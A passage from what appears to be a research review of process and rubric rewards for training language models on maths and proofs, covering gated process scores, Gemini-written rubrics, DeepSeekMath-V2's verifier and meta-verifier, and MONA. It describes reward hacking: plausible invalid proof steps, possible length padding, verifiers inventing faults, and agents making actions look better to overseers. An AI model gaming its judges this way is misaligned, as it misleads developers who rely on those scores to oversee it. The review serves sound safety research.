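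Without the gate, 34.2% of wrong responses got a process score of 3 or more, and accuracy on the test problems fell from 45.65% to 39.13%. Accuracy was 41.30% with a softer gate that let wrong responses keep some reward. Many final questions ask for a proof of a stated claim, so a model can copy the claim and surround it with invalid steps that sound plausible.

The share of high scores is more striking than the loss in accuracy, which was three of the 46 test problems. Tu and colleagues had capped the process score of wrong responses at 3, so those 34.2% received the highest score a wrong response could get. The damage may partly come from using only two responses per group. With two responses, GRPO ignores the size of the difference in reward, as in the medical experiments. Without a gate, a wrong response that scores 3 therefore beats one that scores 2 by as much as a correct response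 beats a wrong one.

The gate is also less independent than a check against an answer key. Because most of the questions ask for proofs, the same judge decides whether the response is correct, using a human reference solution for comparison. In a small blind audit, Tu and colleagues agreed with the judge's verdict on 19 of 20 randomly chosen responses.

### Rubrics in place of the final answer

Mang and colleagues, whose study of "miracle steps" appears in the previous section, replaced the outcome reward entirely with a rubric score. For each problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric listing what a sound solution must justify, whichever valid route it takes. For instance, a rubric might require the solver to check that x isn't 0 before dividing by it. A 4-billion-parameter model then scored the whole response from 0 to 10 against the rubric.

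Mang and colleagues trained two copies of a model for 200 steps, one on final answers and one on rubric scores. With 1,024 attempts per problem, training on rubric scores raised the share of 2024 AIME problems with at least one sound solution from 26.7% to 62.6%. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, and neglected conditions fell from 232 to 113. Harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer and more detailed derivations.

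Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the examples that trained the scorer, and decided which final solutions were sound. The researchers compared its judgments with human ones and found good agreement and no bias toward the rubric-trained model. But over 1,024 attempts, an unsolved problem can count as solved even if Gemini rarely approves an unsound solution, so the fall in miracle steps is more convincing than the 62.6%. The researchers also acknowledge that they couldn't separate the benefit of rubrics from that of a strong teacher.

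The paper's argument that the longer responses aren't a form of reward hacking is weak. It reports a correlation of −0.24 between length and verified correctness, but to rule out padding, it would need to show that extra length didn't raise the rubric score. Of the correct answers that the scorer gave full marks, 17.6% had unsound reasoning, and the scorer stayed fixed throughout training.

### Training on proofs with no final answer

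A proof problem often states its conclusion in advance, so matching final answers gives no reward signal. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used a learned verifier to train a model to write proofs in ordinary language. The verifier gives the whole proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor gaps, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. It doesn't reward separate steps, and GRPO spreads the credit over the whole response.

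The verifier learned from proofs that experts had scored, with a reward of one minus the difference between its score and theirs. It could therefore earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score, even if it invented the faults it reported. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained another model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. Adding the meta-verifier's assessment to the reward raised the measured quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores.

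The proof writer also has to assess its own work. If the format is right, its reward is

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{self-assessment}} .$$

The scoring rewards a writer for honestly reporting failure, but much less than for success. A writer that produces a worthless proof and accurately explains the flaw scores 0.24, while one that calls the same proof perfect scores 0. A correct proof with an accurate assessment scores 1.

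As the writer improved, the researchers retrained the verifier on new proofs that were hard to judge. They sampled many analyses of each proof and kept a low score only if enough analyses found faults that the meta-verifier confirmed. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling. With extensive search at test time, the final model solved five of the six 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Human experts assessed these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's scores.

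Ten months earlier, the same laboratory had written that model-based step rewards inevitably lead to reward hacking. *DeepSeekMath-V2* rewards whole proofs, so it doesn't directly contradict that claim. But it shows that training at scale can succeed with a learned judge of validity when developers keep correcting the judge.

### Objections to relying on a judge

Process supervision moves the weak point from the outcome measure to the judge. *VeriGate*, citing earlier research, warns that policies trained directly on step scores can exploit the scorer's systematic errors, and the experiments with frozen scorers confirm this. Under MONA, according to Farquhar and colleagues, an agent still gains by making an action look better to the overseer than it is. A more capable overseer may not help if it predicts the wrong thing. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden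 nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and so approve the hack.

Rewarding a model for how its reasoning reads can also make the reasoning less informative, because the model may learn to write steps that the judge scores highly instead of the steps that led to its answer.

Judging steps also requires someone to understand them. Uesato and colleagues give the example of chip design, where a program can measure a layout's area and power consumption, but judging each design decision takes detailed expert knowledge. Ought concedes that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single metric, which fits Sutton's bitter lesson. Developers who can easily measure the result will therefore be under pressure to train on it, even if they would have more trust in a system built from well-understood steps.
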